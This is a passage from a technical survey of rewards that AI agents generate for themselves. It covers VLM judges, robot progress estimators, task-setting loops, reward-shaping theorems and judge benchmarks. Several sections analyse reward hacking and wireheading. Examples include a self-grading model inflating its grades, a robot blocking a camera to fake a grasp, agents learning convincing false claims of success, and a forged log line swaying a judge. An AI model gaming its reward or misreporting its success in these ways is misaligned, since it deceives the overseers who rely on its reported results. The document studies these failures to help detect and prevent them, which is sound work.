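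The task setter has no access to the screen and relies on the judge's descriptions. It writes some simple tasks and a short guidebook from a description of a program's opening screen. In a presentation program, one of the first tasks is to add a rectangle. After the agent does this, the judge's description includes a new panel with settings for colour and transparency. The task setter adds these settings to the guidebook and writes a new task, which is to add a green rectangle with 50% transparency. Training lasted three rounds, with about 150 tasks per program in the first.

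The judge examines every screenshot from an attempt because the last one can be misleading. A message that a flight is booked, for example, does not show whether the agent chose the right date. If the attempt failed, the judge identifies the first wrong action. If it succeeded, the judge marks where any redundant actions began. Training reinforces the actions before that point and penalizes the first wrong one.

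During reinforcement learning, GRPO compares several actions on the same screen and gives more reward to those closest to the action the judge approved, for instance by measuring the distance between two clicks. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because a simple formula computes them. However, if the judge approves a wrong action, the formula rewards the agent for actions close to it.

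#### Testing the judge

To test the judge, Sun and colleagues collected attempts by UI-TARS and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 339 tasks from OSWorld, a set of computer tasks with rule-based checks of success. They compared several models' verdicts with the results of those checks. The table gives each model's precision, which is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded.

| Precision on OSWorld (%) | Last screenshot only | All screenshots |
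|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.3 | 20.0 |
| World State Model | not reported | 73.9 |

Seeing the whole attempt helped GPT-4o but made the two Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned worse, probably because their training included few long series of detailed images. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's precision from 20.0% to 73.9%, almost as high as GPT-4o's. The fine-tuned model did about as well on AgentRewardBench, a public benchmark of judges.

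About a quarter of the attempts that the World State Model accepted were failures, as were 90.5% of those it rejected. If 20 out of 100 attempts had succeeded, these figures would mean that it accepted about 12 of the successes and 4 of the 80 failures. Its false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepted, would then be about 5%. The model would be too strict overall, accepting 16 attempts when 20 succeeded, but a quarter of the attempts it rewarded would still be failures.

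The test may slightly overstate the judge's performance, because the judge was trained on 860 attempts at Chrome tasks from OSWorld and the 339 test tasks also include Chrome. On professional and office programs alone, its precision was 69.3%. GPT-4o wrote the verdicts in the training examples, and Sun and colleagues kept only those that agreed with OSWorld's rules, so the judge's training relied on an outside check even though the agent's own training needed none.

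#### Gains on outside checks

OSWorld's rules also measured the agent's progress but played no part in its reward. Across five programs, including the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code, UI-TARS began with an average success rate of 11.3%. Training a separate agent for each program raised this to 32.2%. A single agent that learned from those five agents' successful attempts and then trained further reached 34.5%, compared with 74.5% for people.

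The agent needed an accurate judge to improve. When Sun and colleagues replaced their judge, the World State Model, with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, success in VS Code fell from 13.0% to 11.6% with GRPO, and to 10.1% when the agent imitated the actions the judge approved. The scores are consistent with 23 tasks tried three times each, so these drops amount to one or two attempts, and the safest reading is that the agent learned nothing. With the World State Model, which has a tenth as many parameters, GRPO raised success to 34.8%, and penalizing wrong actions raised it to 37.7%, nearly three times the original rate.

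More detailed feedback also helped. Two earlier training methods that used only this judge's verdict on the whole attempt reached 21.8% across the five programs. However, a human expert would need fewer than 20 steps for each task, and errors may be harder for a judge to find in hours of work. A later section describes other researchers' attempts to correct noisy verdicts while training computer-use agents.

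### Robots that estimate their own progress

A robot in the physical world has no internal game state or saved file to check. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, had a VLM estimate how far the robot was from finishing. They first trained the model, which has 3 billion parameters, on demonstrations. It learned both to imitate the demonstrated actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. One copy then became the policy, and a frozen copy supplied the reward:

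reward = predicted steps remaining before the action − predicted steps remaining after it

If an action reduces the estimate from 30 steps to 27, the robot earns 3. If it then drops the object and the estimate rises to 45, it loses 18. Waiting next to the goal earns nothing, because the estimate stays the same. This avoids the problem that kept the MiniHack agent standing beside its chest.

Ghasemipour and colleagues show what this reward favours by splitting it into two parts. Let V be minus the predicted number of steps remaining, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less (0.9 in their experiments):

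reward = (1 − γ) × V(after) + [γ × V(after) − V(before)]

The part in square brackets is a form of reward shaping that does not change which policy is best. The other part gives higher reward in situations from which the human demonstrators would have finished quickly. This encourages the robot to stay in situations that the demonstrations cover, where the frozen copy's estimates are most likely to be right.

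Their main task was to push one coloured block to another on a table. On real robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to about 88% after about 20 hours of practice. This practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded attempts at this kind of task. Increasing the demonstrations from 20% to 80% of the dataset had made almost no difference. The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which spins when the robot pushes it in the wrong place. Neither copy had seen this task before, yet the success rate rose from about 63% to about 85% in eight hours.

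On the real robots, the frozen copy also ended an attempt when its estimate fell below a small number of steps. One person watched three or four robots and rearranged the blocks when necessary, but did not judge the attempts. Ghasemipour and colleagues do not say who or what counted the successes for the real-world percentages. If the frozen copy counted them, the percentages would have the same weakness as SIMA 2's fixed-task scores.

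The simulated experiments are easier to trust, because a simulator can determine where the blocks are. In one, a model trained on the real table practised in a simulated version, and its success rate rose from about 22% to about 59%. In another, two robot arms had to push a peg into a socket. The cameras could not show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so the researchers supplemented the robot's own estimates with a small reward from the simulator whenever it had.

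Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success can fall if training continues past its peak. They describe this as over-optimizing the reward but leave its cause open. The policy may be reaching situations absent from the demonstrations, where the frozen copy's estimates are unreliable. In simulation, they stopped training when success levelled off. Even if the reward can be computed without measuring real success, a developer needs some such measure to know when to stop training.

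### A proposal to reuse the robot's own vision

A simpler reward would compare the end of an attempt with the end of a successful demonstration. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, a position paper, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose making this comparison with the vision encoder already in the robot's policy, so no separate judge is needed. They have not yet measured any gain. Their industrial robot arm, which learned from 245 demonstrations to place a small green cube in a container, succeeded in 28 of 50 trials (56%), the baseline that self-rewarding would have to beat.

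The encoder turns the final image of each successful demonstration into a vector, and these vectors form a reference bank for the task. After a new attempt, the robot encodes its own final image and calculates:

score = exp(−d / τ)

Here d is the average squared distance to the nearest vectors in the bank, and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An image identical to its references scores 1. The reward can use the lowest score over a short period at the end of the attempt, so a cube that passes briefly over the container does not count.

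Training changes only a small controller that corrects the arm's movements. The encoder stays frozen, so the scoring doesn't change. But if the encoder produces nearly the same vector for a cube inside the container and a cube held just above it, the robot could earn almost full reward without letting go of the cube. Schaffer and colleagues plan to test the score on near misses like this.

They also plan an outside check, in which people will label videos of the attempts without seeing the scores. These labels will not affect training. The judge should accept at most 2% of failed attempts (its false-positive rate) and at least 90% of successful ones. At the current success rate, a judge that just met both targets would have a precision of about 98%, compared with the World State Model's 74%. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 2%, they would need about 150 failed attempts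 with no false positives, but their 50 trials contained only 22 failures.

### When the choice of tasks moves the goal

A task setter that proposes mostly easy tasks can raise the campfire agent's success rate without teaching it anything. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of stick-gathering tasks and 20% of fire-lighting tasks. If the task setter proposes both equally often, the agent succeeds on 55% of its tasks. If nine out of ten tasks are about sticks, it succeeds on 83%. Its skills are the same in both cases, and the judge-truth gap is zero because every verdict is correct.

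A designer can keep the task setter from choosing tasks that are too easy or too hard by rewarding it for medium difficulty. The reward is often p × (1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and it is highest when half of them do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that this score does not measure whether the tasks are new or varied. A task setter could keep asking for sticks from a slightly steeper hillside and still receive full reward when half the attempts succeed.

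*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in text-only mathematics. To solve 3,323 target theorems, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model set practice problems and another tried to prove them in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by a program. The setter's reward was higher for problems that the solver proved less often, as long as it proved them at least once. Over long training runs, the setter learned to make problems artificially complicated. Eventually, more than 80% of them required proving that at least one of two or more statements was true, and the statements were often combined in long, convoluted ways. The proof checker remained reliable throughout, but practising on these problems did not help the solver with the target theorems.

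The remedy was to base each new problem on an unsolved target and to have another copy of the model, the Guide, score the problem's relevance and clarity. The task setter's reward became the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With both measures, the small model solved more of the target theorems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. When Bailey and colleagues removed either measure, the tasks degenerated again. The researchers also contributed to this success by reading the generated problems during a long trial run and telling the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they found.

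*CompassPlay* (2026), which also concerns text and code, instead bases the task setter's reward on a set of reference problems from outside the loop. The reward is higher the more closely the change a generated task would make to the solver's weights matches the direction of the change the reference problems would make. In the coding experiments, the task setter does not see the reference problems, so it cannot copy them. The method rewards usefulness more directly than a success rate does, but someone must first choose reference problems that represent the intended goal.

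There is less evidence from agents that act on screens, but Sun and colleagues compared ways of generating tasks for them. A rival method tended to produce many similar tasks. In VS Code, with Qwen2.5-72B setting the tasks, the rival method led to a success rate of 34.6%, close to the 37.7% achieved with their guidebook. In Celestia, an astronomy program less familiar to the models, the agent trained on the rival's tasks never succeeded, while the one trained with the guidebook succeeded 9.1% of the time. The same judge supplied the rewards in every case, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

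In SIMA 2, the judge also influences what the agent practises, because the task setter uses the judge's scores to find weak skills. If the judge wrongly accepts unlit campfires, fire-lighting will look like a strength and the agent will practise it less. The opposite error could make the agent waste time on a skill it already has. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that, for tasks without an outside check, difficulty is poorly defined and a language model tends to propose tidy, familiar tasks.

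Agents that set their own tasks can also come to favour tasks that are easy to score. A video shows clearly whether a menu is open, but not whether the camp has enough food for the winter. If designers discard tasks on which the judge is unsure, or reward the task setter for clear verdicts, the agent will practise opening menus. A robot would likewise lose the peg-and-socket task from its training, because its cameras cannot show whether it succeeded. The judge's verdicts might then be almost perfectly accurate, because the tasks it could not judge would be gone. Designers could find out what the agent had stopped learning by testing it on tasks that people chose in advance, including those that only a person or a special sensor can check.

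## What theory says about optimising a self-produced reward

Some failures come from how designers turn a score into reward, as when the MiniHack agent stayed beside its chest to keep collecting reward. Others come from errors in the scores themselves. Different theorems apply to each kind of failure.

### Paying for a change in score

Suppose designers add a VLM's score to the campfire agent's task reward. The agent receives a task reward of 10 for lighting the fire, which ends the attempt. The VLM scores each new scene from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a burning fire. A stack of logs scores 0.8 seen from the left and 0.9 seen from the right. Each step's reward counts 0.95 times as much as the previous step's (γ = 0.95).

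An agent standing on the left can walk to the right, walk back and repeat this forever:

0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.95² × 0.9 + … ≈ 17.0

Lighting the fire at once would earn 10, plus at most 1 for the final scene, so the agent earns more by never lighting it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

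Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent only for the change when it moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged. If the VLM's scores serve as potentials, walking to the right gives 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.055, and walking back gives 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.14. Endless walking now adds up to −0.8. Lighting the fire from the left gives 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, provided the potential is zero at the end of the attempt. That is 10 points more than endless walking, the same difference as with the task reward alone.

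The theorem works because each score enters the total twice, once when the agent arrives in a scene and once when it leaves, and the two cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the starting score remains, and the agent can't change it, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. SENSEI's interest reward and the household robot's confidence reward, both given at every step, therefore aren't guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

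The scores still cancel when they are noisy, as a VLM's are, and when a video's score may depend on everything that happened earlier, as long as the program scores each moment once and uses the same number on arrival and departure. The scoring can also change during training. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 theorem covered only fixed potentials, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to changing ones in 2012. But if an attempt runs out of time and the program does not set the last potential to zero, the final score stays in the total, and the agent gains by finishing in front of the logs.

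Potential-based shaping can't replace a task reward, because on its own it would give every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), and training couldn't favour one over another. The robots that estimated their own progress could learn without a task reward because shaping was only one part of their reward. The shaping part cancels, so the whole incentive comes from the other part, which favours situations with few predicted steps remaining. The policy is therefore still rewarded for reaching and staying in a situation where the frozen copy wrongly predicts few remaining steps.

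The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a training run of limited length may never find. A good potential shortens the search, and Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the reward the best policy would earn from there. A poor potential can lengthen the search by drawing the agent to the logs early on, even though the agent eventually gains nothing by staying there.

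### From error rates to the judge-truth gap

When a judge's verdict is the only reward, its errors do not cancel. The attempts it accepts consist of the successes it did not miss and the failures it wrongly accepted:

share accepted = accuracy × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and the miss rate is the share of successes that the judge rejects. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the earlier formula for the judge-truth gap:

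judge-truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × miss rate

The table shows what happens when training raises only the false-positive rate. The numbers are close to those that Zhou measured in text-only mathematics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Miss rate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| False-positive rate | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Share accepted | 0.71 | 0.91 |
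| Judge-truth gap | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Share of accepted attempts that succeeded | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Before training, successes receive an average reward of 0.96 and failures 0.65, a difference of 0.31. Rewards also vary among failures, because those the judge rejects receive 0 and those it accepts receive 1. On a task the policy cannot yet do, every attempt fails, so training can only reinforce failures that look more convincing to the judge. Once the false-positive rate reaches 0.90, the average advantage of a real success shrinks to 0.06.

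The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, which puts a ceiling on the gap:

judge-truth gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The judge can overstate a policy's success rate only by mistakenly accepting failures, so the gap between judged and true success can be no larger than the policy's failure rate. The gap can reach 0.80 for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, but only 0.10 for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

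In this form the ceiling is true by definition, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of attempts. To make it a prediction, Zhou uses the accuracy measured before training, which assumes that training does not make the policy worse. If a bad reward lowered a policy's accuracy from 90% to 50%, the gap could reach 0.50. Zhou also ranks planned training runs by risk, multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of failures. The example scores 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and the same judge with a 90% accurate policy would score 0.065.

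The formula and the ceiling hold for any judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, including a VLM watching video. They also apply to SIMA 2's scores once its threshold turns them into verdicts. An agent in an unfamiliar game usually fails most of its early attempts, so the ceiling gives little protection at that stage.

### A judge that commits to its own answer first

A judge can avoid being persuaded by an attempt if it solves the problem itself first and accepts only answers that match its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes in general:

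false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong

If the judge solves 93% of those problems, it accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the gap is at most 0.80 × 0.07 = 0.056, compared with at most 0.80 for a judge that reads the attempt first. More convincing writing makes no difference, because the judge's answer does not depend on what the policy wrote.

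The bound can also test whether the judge was independent. Zhou told a judge to solve each problem before scoring the attempt it was shown, but it still accepted 72% of wrong attempts, when an independent judge with the same error rate would accept at most 7%. If the judge did compare the attempts with its own solutions, the attempts must have influenced those solutions. Zhou uses the excess, Δ = 0.65, to calculate that at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information passed from the attempt to the judge's solution. In the version that worked, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing.

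Zhou lists three requirements: a final answer that a program can match exactly, a judge that can solve the task, and judge errors that are largely independent of the policy's. Independence matters because the bound uses the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. If both models find the same problems hard, a judge that solves 93% of all problems may solve only 60% of the ones the policy got wrong, and the limit on false positives would then be 40%.

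Video rarely meets the first requirement. There are many ways to light a campfire, so a judge can't plan its own attempt and reject every video that differs from it. Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks a judge could commit to a rubric or a program that tests the result, but leaves this to future work. For example, a VLM could decide before watching that the last frames must show flames above the logs. It could still mistake a sunset for flames, and the bound does not limit such errors.

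### Several judges with the same blind spot

Requiring several judges to all accept a result reduces the number of failures that get through if the judges' errors are independent. For example, if three such judges each accept half of the failures, all three will accept only 12.5% of them.

Zhou assumes instead that the judges respond to a shared signal s, which measures how plausible a failure looks. Each judge's chance of accepting the failure, q(s), never falls as s rises, and once s is fixed the verdicts are independent. It follows that:

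share of failures all accept = average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ average q₁ × average q₂ × average q₃

Suppose half of the failures are clumsy and half are convincing, and each judge accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the convincing ones. Each judge still accepts half of all failures. But all three accept 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5% of them, almost three times the 12.5% expected if their errors were independent. If training then makes every failure convincing, the share that all three accept rises to 73%. As each judge's acceptance rate approaches 100%, so does this share.

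Zhou proved that the same limit applies to majority votes, averages and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. Extra judges still help, since 36.5% is better than 50%, but they can't catch failures that they all accept.

The assumption of a shared signal is realistic when several VLMs watch the same video. If the robot's arm hides the peg, none of them can see it. A second camera breaks the assumption, because an attempt that looks right from one side may look wrong from the other. Checking the game's internal state also breaks it. For agents that act in a world, adding a different source of information is therefore likely to help more than adding another model.

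### Why agreement rewards sharpen

If the judge is a copy of the policy and answers the question itself before grading, it accepts an answer about as often as the policy would give that answer. The reward then measures how often the model already gives an answer, as a majority vote does.

He and colleagues proved where training on such votes leads. Suppose a language model answers one question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. In each round it answers many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model at the start of the round. The best solution multiplies the favourite's probability p by e^(1/β) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

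new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is chosen to make the multiplier 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Probability (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| After 1 round | 57.1 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| After 3 rounds | 84.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| After 5 rounds | 95.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

After ten rounds, answer A has more than 99.8% of the probability. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100%, and if B is correct, it falls from 35% to nearly zero. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases because the calculation never uses the correct answer.

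The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update moves the model at least a fixed fraction of the way to that round's best solution. With only eight answers per vote, B could easily win an early round, and the model might then settle on it. He et al. checked the first assumption on four mathematics problems with 1,024 answers per vote, and the winner never changed.

The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the latest model. If designers always measured it from the original model, A would stop at 57.1% in this example. Even then, a weak penalty would offer little protection. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and A would reach 99.99%.

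The theorem treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights to answer all of them. Errors on different questions may partly cancel in an update, as a later section explains. Shared weights can also lead to failures that the theorem does not predict. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, even though "0" would have been its most common answer to few of them at the start.

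Less is certain about rewards for confidence. He et al. sketch a proof for rewards that rise with the probability of the chosen answer, but they say that self-certainty, the household robot's reward, needs a separate analysis. At any moment, the robot's reward is the same whichever of its 20 actions it takes next, so the reward doesn't directly favour the most likely action, whereas a vote does favour the most likely answer. Self-certainty still encourages the robot to seek situations in which it is confident.

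### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by comparing how two rewards rank policies. Let J be a policy's expected total under each reward. The true reward and its substitute are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_substitute(π) > J_substitute(π′)

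In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much, so the reward is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is unhackable because it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

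Substitute rewards that can be increased without ever lowering the intended reward are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, two rewards are unhackable in this sense only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless the two sets of weights favour the same changes in behaviour, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. This can happen even among policies that score almost perfectly on the substitute.

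For a finite set of policies, however, they found that a safe substitute with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on one line, a condition the original theorem left out.

The first theorem does not apply to a VLM policy. A game has far more possible screens than the network has weights, so training cannot adjust the policy's behaviour on every screen separately. A computer also stores weights with limited precision, so the set of possible policies is finite, though enormous. A safe substitute may therefore exist, but the theorem gives no reason to think a VLM's verdict would be one. The proofs also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, so a verdict on a whole video fits only if the state includes everything recorded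 so far.

A large judge-truth gap does not by itself make a reward hackable. Suppose the judge accepts every kind of failure at the same rate, 65%, and every kind of success at 96%. Then:

share accepted = 0.65 + 0.31 × accuracy

This judge ranks policies exactly by their accuracy, even though its gap is 0.51 when accuracy is 20%. It becomes hackable when it accepts some kinds of failure more often than others, because a policy can then increase its reward by changing how it fails.

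Calling a reward "hackable" means only that some change in behaviour would raise the reward while serving the intended goal less well. Training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts behaviour that would serve the goal extremely well but earn little reward, even when training is unlikely to produce it, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

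In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to substitute rewards that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a substitute is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

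Optimisation that leaves the true success rate unchanged is a borderline case under both definitions. In the example where the false positive rate rises from 0.65 to 0.90, true success stays at 20%. If the final policy were the best one for that judge, the reward would not be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because true success did not fall. The two policies don't show a reversal in the stricter sense either, since they succeed equally often. Adding a third policy that succeeded slightly more often but failed less convincingly would create a reversal. Whichever definition is used, 91% reported success with 20% real success is a serious failure for someone running such a system.

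Both the reward and the world model can mislead an agent that learns inside the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. This is almost unavoidable over large sets of policies, even with a correct reward, and it can still happen when the agent is limited to a finite set. An agent trained in Genie 3 could therefore learn to rely on something that works only there, even if the judge is perfect.

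### Agents that control their own reward signal

Reward tampering, or wireheading, is a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how the reward is measured. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes an agent whose reward depends on observations, such as camera images, while its designers care about the true state of the world. A tampering action changes the observations directly, whereas ordinary actions affect them only by changing the world.

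They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action earning 1 is always available, and that ordinary actions earn at most some lower amount r on average. An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it instead takes one ordinary action and then continues as well as possible, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least:

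1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

Tampering is therefore always better, however much the agent values later rewards. For example, a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward does best by giving itself full marks whatever it wrote.

Africa and Ting tested self-graded rewards in two small text-only language models. When Llama 3.1 8B was rewarded with its own grades for one-sentence summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' overlap with reference texts was only about 0.05. Overlap reached about 0.20 when it was the reward instead. When the model graded itself but the grades did not affect its reward, they still exceeded the overlap score by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added the rest. A model could also inflate its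 grades and still learn the task, as Mistral 7B did when it reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic.

An agent with a separate VLM judge cannot set its own reward directly, but it often controls the judge's visual input. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between the camera and an object, so that the learned reward counted the object as grasped. The campfire agent does something similar when it turns towards the sunset. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the camera's position is part of the state of the world, which is why Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise.

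The assumption that tampering always earns full reward is too strong for a VLM judging video. The sun sets only once a day in the game, and the judge may not be fooled every time. But training can still reinforce a trick that works only some of the time. If the agent's attempts to light a fire earn 0.3 on average and the sunset earns 0.6, training will favour the sunset until the agent gets better at lighting fires.

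## Tests of the judge before any training

Designers can measure many of a judge's errors before it supplies any rewards. They collect attempts whose outcomes they know, run the judge on each one, and calculate its false-positive rate and miss rate. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. A judge that gives every attempt the same verdict scores 50%, regardless of how many attempts succeeded.

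### Why precision matters more than accuracy

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its verdicts would be as rewards. Suppose the campfire agent lights a fire in 10 of 100 attempts. A judge that rejects every attempt is 90% accurate but never rewards a fire. A judge that accepts 91% of successes and 11% of failures is 89% accurate, but it accepts about 9 fires and 10 failures, so more than half of its rewards go to failures.

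Precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, exposes this problem:

precision = success rate × (1 − miss rate) / share accepted

The second judge's precision is 48% for this agent, but it would be 89% for an agent that succeeds half the time. A published precision therefore applies only to agents that succeed about as often as those in the test. The same judge will be less precise for an agent early in training, which succeeds less often.

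Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) chose precision as the main measure in *AgentRewardBench* because some agents learn by imitating the attempts a judge accepts. Accepting a failure gives the agent a bad example to copy, whereas rejecting a success leaves it with one fewer example. Precision does not measure whether the accepted failures are all of one kind, which a policy could learn to repeat.

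### Judges of computer use

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents built on four models, and six experts labelled the attempts. When a second expert relabelled a sample, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o came closest, at 69.8%, when given a text description of the final page instead of a screenshot.

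The rules that normally score these tasks had higher precision (83.8%) but recognized only 55.9% of the successes. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. So a verifiable reward can also be wrong, though most of its mistakes here were missed successes.

A newer test, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also covers Windows, Ubuntu and Android. It contains 1,019 attempts by agents from four model families, and 43% of the attempts succeeded. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers examined the quarter on which they disagreed. The researchers then tested 27 VLMs as judges, giving each one the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. A subset of 284 hard attempts, 70% of them failures, consists mostly of cases on which the labellers disagreed.

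| Error rates (%) | False positives, all | Missed successes, all | False positives, hard | Missed successes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 0.2 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 33.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%. GPT-5.2 was unusually strict, but most judges were too lenient, especially the small open models that a developer might use as both policy and judge.

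GPT-4o is the only judge tested on both AgentRewardBench and OSReward. Its error rates on OSReward imply a precision of about 70%, nearly the same as on AgentRewardBench. Claude Opus 4.8's error rates on OSReward imply a precision of about 86%. The two benchmarks differ in tasks and success rates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best judges have improved since 2025.

In two-thirds of wrong verdicts on OSReward, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left unfinished. In a typical case from AgentRewardBench, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put the right box in the cart and stopped. The judge accepted the attempt and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

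Cost often keeps developers from using the best judges. Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained a cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, which would produce the same number of verdicts for about $68. They trained it mainly on about 97,000 examples that strong judges had labeled almost unanimously. This training lowered the starting model's false-positive rate from 40.1% to 14.0% but raised its miss rate from 1.1% to 13.4%.

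### Screenshots, text and video

A judge that can see the screen may still rely mostly on text. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when they reran the same judge with some randomness.

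Some of this reliance is sensible, because the record contains things the last screenshots may not show, such as what the agent typed. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions led to a drop of only 1.8 points. But the policy writes the reasoning, so training on the verdicts could teach it to write more convincing claims of success. In a robotics example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), one false log line reversed a VLM's correct verdict. A later section covers such manipulated attempts.

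Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, removed the agent's text from the judge's input. Their judge, ExeVRM, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B that receives only the instruction and a video with one image per step. On 789 test videos, half of them successes, it was 84.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the best general model, Seed-2.0 Pro.

ExeVRM was more accurate than Seed-2.0 Pro because it recognized more successes (87.7% compared with 74.7%). Its precision was slightly lower (82.9% compared with 83.9%), and these figures imply that it accepted about 18% of failures, compared with about 14% for Seed-2.0 Pro. For a policy that rarely succeeds, the higher rate of accepted failures could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

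The source of the failures also matters. About a quarter of the test videos show agents attempting OSWorld tasks, with rules deciding whether they succeeded. Most of the others come from successful demonstrations. To create failures from these, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a different instruction that the recording did not fulfil, so the video shows someone doing another task rather than an agent almost finishing the right one. On the agents' own attempts, ExeVRM was 82.5% accurate and Seed-2.0 Pro was 85.1% accurate. ExeVRM's precision on these attempts was 85.9%, still higher than the 73.9% that SEAgent's judge achieved on a different sample of OSWorld attempts.

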